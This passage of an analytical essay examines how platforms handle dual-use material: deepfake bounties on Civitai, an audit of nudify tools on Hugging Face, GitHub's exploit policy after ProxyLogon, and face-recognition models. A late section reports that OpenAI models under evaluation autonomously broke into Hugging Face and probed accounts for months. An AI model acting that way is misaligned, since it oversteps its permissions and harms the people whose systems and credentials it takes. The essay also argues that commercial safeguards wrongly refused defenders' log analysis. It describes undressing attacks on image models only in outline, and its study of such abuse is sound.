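Civitai went further by letting users request a particular model from the community and reward the best one with a virtual currency, which members could buy with real money, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Some requests were for a style or composition. Many were for the likeness of a celebrity or social media influencer, almost always a woman, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who found a bounty for her likeness, told 404 Media that she had faced misuse of her image for years and did not know what she could do about it.

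Before Civitai introduced bounties, a LoRA of a given woman would exist only if somebody who wanted one knew how to train it, or knew someone who did. With bounties, anyone who wanted one could pay a stranger to train it, and the stranger needed no interest in the victim. Some of these files would probably never have existed otherwise. Although Civitai's staff trained nothing, offering bounties therefore contributed more than storing files that people had already made.

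Civitai also had what Wagner and Cetinic call a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which ranked members who made models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic object to the name because the ranking included models of YouTubers and Instagrammers, many of whom could not afford to get fake pornography of themselves removed from the internet. Members could give creators Buzz, the site's currency, and vote for models to appear in its online image generators.

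A general list of popular models may promote a harmful one by accident, but a leaderboard for copying real people exists only because someone at the company decided this was worth ranking. Running such a leaderboard comes closer to the conduct that lost Grokster its case than storing any number of models does. In Civitai's defence, it rewarded likenesses rather than nudes, and it prohibited explicit pictures of real people on its own pages. That defence is weaker because the site hosted so much pornography that its staff could easily predict that many of these likenesses would be used to make more.

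By Civitai's own ratings, the share of its images that were not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic partly blame the site's reward system, but they had no similar site without rewards to compare, so their figures don't establish the cause. The models also improved over those two years, and the site's audience may have changed. Automatic classifiers tend to flag pictures of women as explicit more readily than pictures of men, but this could explain the rise only if the classifiers or the mix of pictures changed.

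Offering bounties and running models are hard to rank on a single scale of how far a platform takes part. A bounty can target one particular woman, though it does little of the abuser's work. When a platform runs the model for him, it does nearly all of that work, but through a service open to everyone.

### Running the model: the AI Forensics audit

The July 2026 audit by AI Forensics examined whether people were trying to make fake nudes in Hugging Face Spaces and whether anything would stop them.

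The researchers began by collecting the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each, on June 25, 2026. They then had the language model GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produced images or video. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan puts the number reviewed at nearly 500 in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3%, or about 15, showed any sign of checking the output. Most of those relied on a standard component of Stable Diffusion that looks for sexually explicit pictures and returns an error when it finds one. None checked the user's prompt or the uploaded photograph.

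The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* misreported this as Hugging Face enforcing its policy on just 3% of the tools. The 3% are Spaces whose developers had written a check into their own code, so the figure doesn't measure how often the company's staff remove content. Reading a Space's code can also miss safeguards elsewhere, especially in the model, which may refuse the request.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ordering listed as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless, without trying any tricks. Seven of the nine models produced the image. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to The Next Web. One request to nine models is too small a test to give a failure rate, but it shows that no skill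 was necessary. The researchers describe testing the underlying models, although press reports often said that seven of nine Spaces had undressed the woman. A Space with its own filter might have blocked the result, but very few Spaces had one.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers put up decoy image-editing Spaces. These looked like working editors but recorded each request and returned a generic error message instead of an image. The researchers did not advertise anything sexual, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

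| Requests in one week | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All, without duplicates | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Did so to a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Concerned a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The remaining requests were for ordinary photo editing, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a follow-up on detecting such tools, reports that 96% of the requests for NCII concerned people who were not public figures. It also reports that "up to 4.5%" of all requests were about children, which would be about 49 requests rather than 53, a difference too small to matter.

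A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many of the people in the pictures were real. Bouchaud and Faddoul's definition of NCII requires a real person who can still be identified in the altered picture. Someone who uploads a picture of a computer-generated woman and asks for her clothes to be removed has not abused anyone. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that they can't tell how common this was. Most of the 655 requests were probably not of this kind, since someone who only wants an imaginary nude can ask for one without uploading a picture. But that is a guess about motives, and the number of intended victims could be well below 655.

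The number of people who made the requests is also unknown, because the researchers chose not to log accounts or internet addresses. A visitor who got an error might well have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would probably have counted separately, so a few persistent visitors could account for a large share of the total. The researchers also give no error rate for Gemma's sorting.

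It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound for Spaces like these, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because theirs were not branded as nudifiers. People who want a background removed have dozens of good tools, including the big chatbots. Those tools tend to refuse requests to undress a colleague, so people who want that go looking for an obscure editor that might do it. A new, unknown Space could therefore attract an unusually high share of sexual requests. The figure also covers only one week and is weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general. But even if the proper figure for popular editors were a tenth as large, people would still regularly be asking Hugging Face's computers to undress someone.

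The audit shows attempts and capability separately. The decoys produced no pictures, and the model test used an invented woman. It is reasonable to combine the two findings, since most of the models tested would have fulfilled the simplest of these requests, but they don't show how many fake nudes the platform produced.

Several parties contribute when someone uses a Space to undress a person in an image, and Hassan asked Hugging Face to set out the respective roles of the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service. Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards, which puts the omission on the developers. That is true, but it leaves out Hugging Face's own part. If the operator left, someone else could copy the page in minutes, but without the computer that Hugging Face supplies for a typical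 free Space, a visitor with no skill would get nothing.

The Next Web reports that defenders of open source say a repository is not a nudify service, and that blaming the infrastructure would also mean blaming GitHub and every cloud provider. They are right about repositories, but Hugging Face both stores models and runs them. GitHub did not run models for visitors when Gorwa and Veale compared the marketplaces. Cloud providers do run their customers' programs, but they normally bill those customers and don't usually display their work in a searchable gallery for the public to try for free. The defenders' argument is more persuasive about purpose, because nobody has shown that Hugging Face built Spaces for abuse or wants it there. Bouchaud and Semenzin expressly say they don't accuse the company of being the source of the tools.

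The case for precautions is therefore strongest when a platform runs a model, even if its motives are innocent. Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across its whole platform is not technically possible, but that limit on its capacity would not reduce its contribution to any misuse. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

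### What the rules say and what stays online

Gorwa and Veale suggest that moderators can judge a model by what its maker intends, what people have done with it or what people could do with it. Intention is the easiest to check because the title and description often reveal it. To learn about actual misuse, moderators have to watch what happens outside the platform, and judging potential misuse requires staff who can foresee it. Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai combine these criteria in different ways.

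Hugging Face had no public rules when it began hosting models. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, did little more than require content to be lawful and not misleading and let the company remove whatever it chose. After GPT-4chan, it wrote a longer policy. The August 2022 version had clear guidelines for "human" content, such as comments, but for "technical" content, meaning models and datasets, it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company dropped the distinction and listed what it would restrict in both categories. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

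ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, archives the current wording of Hugging Face's content policy. According to its *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", all sexual content involving minors, and content that violates someone's privacy. A clause in its *Hugging Face Content Policy*, captured in August 2026, also requires people to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimise the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. That clause, which ConductAtlas labels as being for Australian users, doesn't mention fake nudes of adults.

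These rules fit a finished picture better than they fit a model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that a model of a real person need not be used for anything unlawful, and makes sexual pictures only if someone asks for them. Licences address part of this problem. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid using a model for realistic depictions of other people without declaring that they are synthetic, and Hugging Face restricts content that breaches its licence. But someone who openly labels a fake nude as fake has not broken that term.

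GitHub judges projects mainly by their intended use. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed to make sexually explicit media of people without their consent, or that encourage or even suggest doing so. GitHub's staff may consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and what kind of help its maintainers give. A separate page, *Sexually Obscene Content*, bans pornography and NCII themselves, with possible exceptions for artistic, educational, historical or journalistic work. A face-swapping program can stay on GitHub if its maintainers turn away people who want to make pornography, as the leaders in Widder and colleagues' study did. Maintainers can easily evade this rule by deleting the incriminating text and keeping the code. The rule still does some good, because abusers then lose the text that would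 have led them to the project.

Civitai once allowed models of real people but prohibited members from publicly sharing explicit pictures of them. Making such pictures was the most predictable use of the models, and the ban covered only those the staff could see. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai then stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. The same changes banned depictions of incest and certain fetishes, though the site remained far more tolerant of pornography than GitHub. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It thus withdrew its help in stages, starting with reward and promotion and ending with storage. The present rule depends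 only on whom a model depicts, so moderators no longer need to guess at the maker's purpose, but it also excludes harmless models of actors.

Hugging Face's practice has departed furthest from its written rules. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. Many were copies of files that Civitai had banned. Their file names were explicit, and most of the models were add-ons meant for image generators that specialise in pornography. One, for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, had been online for almost five months. The company's head of communications invited people to report such content. After the journalists sent links to everything they had found, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the few accounts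 that had uploaded most of them.

The usual difficulty with dual-use models does not explain this, because the uploaders had stated their purpose in the file names. A moderator could have applied the policy without running anything or predicting anyone's behaviour. The problem continued after that year. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, finds similarly uneven enforcement against hacking tools. His article links to a June 2026 Transformer report on nudification tools on the site that targeted a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. In August, after the audit and Hassan's letter, Bouchaud and Faddoul automatically tested Hugging Face's image-editing Spaces and still found several that would undress whoever was in the photograph.

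## Exploit code: allowing research and stopping active attacks

Code hosts dealt with dual-use files long before anyone uploaded a nudifier. Security researchers publish exploits, which are programs that break into other programs, and defenders and criminals often run the same code. A moderator can usually guess what the uploader of a file called "undress" wants, but he can tell very little from an exploit about who will download it, though he knows that some downloaders will be criminals. If knowing that were enough to create a duty to remove the file, no host could carry security research. Exploit code therefore raises the question of how much more a host must know before it should act.

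### Flaws, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading other people's email. Once the program's maker learns of the mistake, it can release a patch, a correction that protects only the customers who install it. Anyone, including attackers, can compare the patched program with the old one to find the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers were already using when the public first heard of it.

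An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers often write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that the vulnerability is real but may need more work before it is much use in an attack. An attack framework such as Metasploit puts many exploits into one program with shared controls. Companies pay testers to run Metasploit against their networks, and ransomware gangs also use it in their attacks.

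GitHub is now the main place to find exploits. In *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026) examined CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and found that 48% of the links labelled as exploits in entries from 2018 to 2025 led to GitHub. For entries from 2006 to 2010, the leading source was Exploit-DB, a community archive whose reviewers check some of the submissions. Akhoundali and colleagues suspect that researchers moved partly because they can publish on GitHub under their own names without waiting for a review.

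### The ProxyLogon dispute

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was breaking into Exchange, its email server software, through four zero-days that became known as ProxyLogon. Microsoft released patches and urged customers to install them. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reported that the hackers got into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. Other groups began attacking once they learned of the flaws, and by March 8 Microsoft was reporting that several of them were targeting unpatched servers.

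Two days later, Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. He had worked it out from the patches, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). GitHub disabled the file about six hours later. A spokesperson said that exploit code has educational and research value, but that this code concerned a new vulnerability "that is being actively exploited".

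The code did not work as posted because Jang had deliberately left errors in it, "just for trolling the reader", as Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) quotes him. Three researchers got it to work after some adjustments, so the errors would have stopped a beginner but not a competent attacker. Jang told Vice that the removal was "ok" and that he had only wanted to warn people to patch before it was too late.

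Other researchers were angrier. Tavis Ormandy, in a post that appears in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, regretted that nobody can share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Some people suspected a double standard, because Microsoft owns GitHub and GitHub had left up exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, replied that he had seen GitHub remove those too, and he doubted that Microsoft had played any role. But The Record attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team. Whoever made the decision, Microsoft both owned the host and made the vulnerable software, and outsiders could not check which of those interests had determined the outcome.

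The argument about patching was more substantial. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said that a public exploit can push organisations to install a patch. Others answered that some small organisations can't patch quickly, however alarmed they are. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought that researchers should study exploits in private and publish only the resulting defensive advice (all reported in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*).

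The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal had kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers passed it around underground forums. But the code was still on GitLab, a rival host, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021), and GitHub later let Jang and others upload it again. Defenders and attackers could therefore both still get it, which weakens Tenable's complaint as well as GitHub's case for removing the code. The removal probably made little difference, except to persuade many researchers that GitHub might delete their work without warning.

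### How GitHub rewrote its rule

On April 29, 2021, GitHub published a draft policy and asked for comments. Its chief security officer, Hanley (2021), wrote in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* that GitHub would ban "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" in support of research.

The draft's wording was much less clear than that. It banned anything that contained exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". It also let GitHub restrict research code that still posed a risk after reports of abuse. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reports that most commenters disliked the draft. Jason Lang, a consultant, said that GitHub was making itself the police of what counts as harm, and that by some people's definition all of Metasploit would qualify. Robert Graham of Errata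 Security objected that hackers had already built automatic downloads of his code into their attacks, so he would be breaking the new rule because of what they did, without having changed anything himself.

vollmera (2021), the contributor who opened the public discussion, recorded two rounds of revisions, on May 3 and May 20. GitHub adopted the final version in June and admitted that its earlier language had been too broad. According to The Cyber Post, the company wrote that "we do not intend or want to adjudicate intent" for dual-use projects.

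GitHub's current rule forbids using the platform to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling hijacked computers. GitHub defines these harms as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. It welcomes research into vulnerabilities and exploits, and assumes that the people who post it mean well.

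GitHub makes an exception in rare cases, when attackers abuse a dual-use file very widely and use GitHub to deliver it during an attack. It may then restrict that copy, usually by putting it behind a login. It disables or removes a file only as a last resort, when a login won't work. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub tries to contact the owner, who can appeal. It also advises people who post dangerous research to label it and give a contact address, but doesn't require this.

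### What GitHub has to know

GitHub's staff always know that criminals download exploits, and in March 2021 they also knew that criminals were attacking the flaw that Jang's code targeted. But their public statement gave no sign that anybody had used Jang's code in an attack. The present exception applies only when GitHub knows of such use, so under today's rule it would probably have had to leave the file alone. With good evidence of abuse, GitHub could have removed the file without first restricting access to it, because Jang had posted the code as a gist (a short post outside a full project), which GitHub can't put behind a login.

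This is a demanding standard, but GitHub can sometimes meet it. When a security firm investigates a break-in, it can often see where the attackers' software fetched its files and report the address. The login requirement should stop a hijacked server from fetching the file automatically during an attack, while an honest researcher only has to sign in. A criminal can still get the file by opening a free account.

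The standard's weakness is that it depends on evidence of harm, so GitHub restricts an exploit only after attackers have hurt many people. The rule also doesn't cover attackers who copy the file to their own server. In effect, GitHub has agreed only to keep its platform from being used to deliver attacks, not to slow the spread of exploits.

GitHub is stricter with npm, the registry it runs, from which programmers' computers download ready-made JavaScript components. It regards npm as a place for installing and running code, "and not for research", so someone who uploads an exploit there can hardly rely on the presumption of good intent. This is probably because a person who finds an exploit on GitHub normally has to choose to run it, while a component from npm may end up running on thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of it. Hugging Face could similarly allow a file in its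 repositories but refuse it in its Spaces.

### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Attackers use only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) put the share at 3.7% over two years, and later counts mostly fall between 2% and 5%. Published exploit code is one sign that a vulnerability is among those attackers use. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), used published code as one of its 1,477 inputs.

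Flaws with published exploit code can be attacked more often even if the code doesn't cause the attacks, because serious flaws attract both researchers and attackers. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are serious. Attackers use 30% of the serious flaws and 1% of the others, regardless of whether exploit code has been published. Researchers publish code for half of the serious flaws and 2% of the others. Attackers will then use about 15 of the 68 flaws with published code, or 22%, and about 24 of the 932 without it, or 2.6%. A flaw with published code is more than eight times as likely to be attacked, even though the code has no effect in this example.

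The ProxyLogon attacks began before Jang published the exploit code, and this order is common. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a review of the measurements, cites a count by Charrier and Weiner in which 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in 2023 were zero-days. An exploit published after disclosure can't have started those attacks, though it may have helped them spread. The date an exploit became available is also often unknown. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a study that tried to predict which flaws would get a working exploit, could establish that date in only 10% of cases.

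Published code may also make attacks easier to detect. Researchers at the Cyentia Institute found a strong relationship between the release of exploit code and its use in attacks, but they warned, in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, that the release might help detection rather than cause more attacks. Security companies can use a public exploit to set their sensors to recognize the attack, and then record attacks they would otherwise have missed.

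One way to deal with the difference in seriousness is to compare attacks on the same vulnerability over time. Bilge and Dumitras, whose results also appear in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, also found that attacks rise in the short run after a disclosure and after a patch. Both studies measure the effect of news about a vulnerability getting out. An announcement, a patch and an exploit often appear within days of each other, so neither study shows how much of the rise would have happened if researchers had kept the exploit to themselves.

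The most useful comparison for a host is between full disclosure, in which a researcher publishes everything about a vulnerability at once, and limited disclosure, in which the researcher first tells only a small group. Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks following each kind in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University course summary of the study, the total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the life of the vulnerability and died away sooner.

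Selection may again explain some of this, since researchers choose which flaws to publish in full and may choose differently for the dangerous ones. If the result is right, the timing of a host's restrictions on an exploit matters a lot. An attack in the first week hits far more unpatched machines than the same attack a year later, so a delay of a few weeks could prevent real harm even if it prevented no attacks in the long run. A permanent ban would add little further benefit.

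Free publication also removes the obstacle of price. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied an underground market where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000, and found that high prices hindered their large-scale use. This suggests that some attackers would do more if exploits were free. But the exploits on such a market are presumably better finished than Jang's, so a free proof of concept may not replace them.

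Some newer evidence suggests the opposite. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, to a group of large American organisations so that they could secure their own software and open source programs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares what happened next at 13 of them with what happened at Chinese firms, which could not get the model, and at 26 other large firms that did not yet have it.

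Disclosures by the 13 firms rose by about two thirds relative to the 26, and so did the number of their vulnerabilities with public exploit code. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the flaws they expect to bring the best return. If so, more exploit code would affect which flaws they choose more than how much they attack.

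That is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence here than it sounds. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited vulnerabilities but not a moderate rise, and he follows each flaw for at most three months. The organisations also found more flaws, rather than publishing exploits for flaws that would otherwise have had none, and researchers published code for about the same share of flaws as before. Attackers would probably have ignored many of these flaws anyway.

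Based on these studies, publishing an exploit probably leads to earlier attacks and enables some attackers who could not have written one themselves. Nobody has shown that it greatly increases the total number of attacks. The risk is greatest in the first days after a patch, which is when researchers now publish. Akhoundali and colleagues found that the median gap between a CVE entry and the first related exploit on GitHub was six days in 2023 and 2024, and one day in 2025.

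### What defenders do with the same code

The CVE catalogue grows by more than 200 entries a day, so a company with thousands of machines can't patch everything and has to decide which updates to install tonight and which can wait. A working exploit helps because staff can run it against their own systems to find out whether they are exposed and whether the patch worked.

Akhoundali and colleagues used exploit code on GitHub as a warning signal. For each vulnerability, they counted the users who had created, copied or starred a project containing an exploit for it. A cut-off of 12 people worked best, scoring about 0.51 on a scale where 1 would mean catching every exploited flaw with no false alarms. That is only moderately good, but the signal is free and anyone can compute it. The maintainers of EPSS have built a modified version into their latest release. The researchers also checked other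 reports about flaws that had exploits on GitHub and identified 14 exploited vulnerabilities that were missing from the standard lists.

All this depends on ordinary defenders being able to find the code. Requiring a login would hardly hinder them, but removing the code would, and so would a rule that drove researchers to private forums, where large security companies have contacts and a hospital's two-person IT department has none. Most of the image models in the last section offer no comparable benefit, because a woman can't use a LoRA of her own face to protect herself the way an administrator can use an exploit to protect the server it targets.

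### When a model can write the exploit

Jang needed about a week to turn Microsoft's patches into an exploit, and anyone without his skill had to wait for him or someone like him to do it. AI systems have begun to remove that wait. According to Mosk, Claude Mythos Preview needs only a short instruction and access to a program. It reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

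The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, it scored 57.2, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7.

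An attacker who has a model like this gains very little from one more exploit on GitHub, because he can produce his own from the patch, perhaps within hours. Taking down a proof of concept therefore delays attacks less than it did in 2021, which strengthens the case for leaving research code alone. A published exploit still helps attackers who lack such a model or can't get past its safeguards, and nobody has measured how many of them there are.

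The model's weights matter much more than any single exploit, which works against one flaw only until people patch it. Someone who downloads a model that writes exploits can attack flaws that nobody has found yet. Hosts can't easily recognise such models and handle them separately, because the ability can arise without training for it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking, and the ability came with better reasoning about code. A future open-weight model that is equally good at programming will probably be about as good at writing exploits, and its model card may truthfully describe it as a programming assistant.

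### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent system attacked Hugging Face itself. It uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with public models or Spaces. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

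They first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the log outside their own systems.

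Clément Delangue told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to look at malicious code during an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing.

Both men were speaking before anyone knew who the intruder was. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken in while it was evaluating them (Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Delangue said he believed there had been no malicious intent. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site since May (CNA (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for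 weaknesses*). The break-in is therefore poor evidence about what criminals do with open-weight models, since no criminal and, as far as anyone has reported, no open-weight model was on the attacking side.

It is better evidence of the harm restriction can do. The blocked requests were legitimate and urgent, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GitHub can't reliably distinguish them either, but it assumes its users mean well, while the commercial providers assumed the opposite. A provider has more reason for caution, since it runs the model itself. But a defender who is refused during an attack may have no time to appeal.

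It is less certain how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face. The company did not name the providers or say how long the refusals held it up, and it has a commercial interest in open models. The delay can't have been very long if the whole analysis took hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer less restricted models to vetted security professionals, but a company has to arrange that access before it needs it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume that their AI tools will work on real attack material. Vetted access would not have kept the credentials in-house, however, and a small firm may never apply for it. The episode is an argument for keeping some capable models available to people who can run them privately, though Hugging Face itself wrote that it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted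 models.

### Which parts of the rule suit models

Much of GitHub's procedure would work for a model host. Staff can presume good intent when a model has serious legitimate uses and nothing in its description suggests otherwise. They can restrict the copy that someone is abusing and leave similar research alone, require users to log in for access before resorting to removal, and tell the owner how to appeal. The appeal will matter more if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, because the host will then belong to a company with its own products to protect, as GitHub did in 2021.

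Requiring evidence of widespread abuse works badly for models. Investigators can often trace a break-in to a particular file, but they can seldom trace a fake nude to the model that made it, so a host that waits for proof that a specific LoRA has caused harm will usually never get it. The uploader's stated purpose is much better evidence for these files than for exploits, and the host should act on it without waiting for a victim. GitHub's ban on projects designed for NCII already works this way.

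Temporary restriction doesn't work for machine learning models either. An exploit becomes much less useful as people install the patch, so a host can block it for a month and then restore it with little risk. A model that makes sexual images of a real woman doesn't become safer with time, because no patch can protect her from it.

GitHub can wait for an attack before acting because each exploit targets one flaw, and often a patch already exists. Waiting doesn't work for open-weight models that write exploits, because by the time anyone has traced a wave of attacks to a particular model, it is too late to recall the weights. The useful decision has to be made before release, when the only evidence is from tests of what the model can do. The developer is best placed to run those tests. A host can reasonably ask to see the results for the few models strong enough to matter, but it has to weigh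 them against the needs of defenders like Hugging Face's own staff, who benefited in July from the release of GLM-5.2.

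## Facial recognition and surveillance models: when the intended use is the disputed one

Facial recognition often lacks the distinction between intended use and misuse that GitHub's rule on exploits relies on. Criminals who break into a hospital with a researcher's exploit are using it against its stated purpose, but a man who photographs a stranger on a train and learns her name from a face search engine is using the product as intended.

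A ban on "misuse" settles very little, because people disagree about which uses are proper. Suppose three customers run the same face-matching model. A bank compares a woman's selfie with her passport because she has asked to open an account. A stadium compares every visitor with a list of people it has banned for fighting. A police force compares everyone at a demonstration with driving licence photographs. The dispute is about who is searching, whom they are searching for and whether those people agreed, and a moderator can't learn any of that by inspecting the model's weights.

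Better engineering doesn't resolve the dispute either. Widder and colleagues would call it a harm of implementation when a recogniser confuses innocent people with suspects, and developers can reduce such errors. But a more accurate recogniser is also a better tool for following dissidents, so fixing the errors can increase the harm to them.

### From a photograph to a name

Software usually takes four steps to name the person in a photograph. Microsoft's documentation for Face, a service it rents to other companies, clearly separates these steps.

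First, a detection model finds the faces in a picture and draws a box around each. Detection is enough to count the people in a queue or blur bystanders in a video, but it can't tell one person from another.

A second model turns the face in the box into a list of numbers, which Microsoft calls a facial template. Developers train this model on photographs of a great many people, with many photographs of each person. They adjust it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Popular open models produce 128 or 512 numbers per face.

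Next, a program measures how close two lists are, for example by subtracting one from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. Microsoft's service reports a score between 0 and 1, and two faces count as a match if their score exceeds a chosen threshold. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Comparing a single pair of faces, as the bank does with the selfie, is called verification, while comparing one face with everybody in a database is called identification.

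The last step is to look up the name that belongs to the matching template. Microsoft's service stores only a random identifier with each template, so the customer has to supply the list that connects identifiers to people.

Identification produces more errors than verification because each search involves many comparisons. Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match among N people is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, provided the comparisons are independent. That is about 1% for 10,000 people and 63% for a million. With 50 million people, a search would return about 50 wrong names on average.

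In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran pictures of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's recognition service. The service matched 28 of them to criminal mug shots, according to Fortune (2020). Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% instead of the much higher one it recommended to police. A stricter threshold would have removed many of the false matches, though it would also miss more true ones. But police officers in a hurry could also leave the default unchanged.

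### Which parts anyone can download

Anyone can get the first three steps for free. The InsightFace project, for example, publishes detectors and recognisers on GitHub. Its developers allow only non-commercial research with the trained models, but a stalker can ignore that restriction. Hardware is hardly an obstacle either, since a template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes and an ordinary laptop can store the two gigabytes needed for a million people. Photographs for training a new recogniser are also available, because several large face datasets kept circulating after their makers withdrew them.

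Identifying a stranger from a photograph requires a database of named faces, which is harder to get than a recognition model. A downloaded recogniser can show that two photographs are of the same woman, but not who she is. Governments have passport and licence photographs, and social networks have billions of pictures with names attached, but everyone else has to collect their own.

The history of Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, shows how much such a product depends on collecting pictures. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who exposed the company in January 2020, writes in *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) that its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, was not a specialist in facial recognition and started from research papers and code he found on GitHub. The company then copied pictures from Facebook, Venmo and many other sites, and had more than three billion by the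 time of Hill's first report. The code on GitHub helped Clearview, but it could not identify strangers until the company had the pictures.

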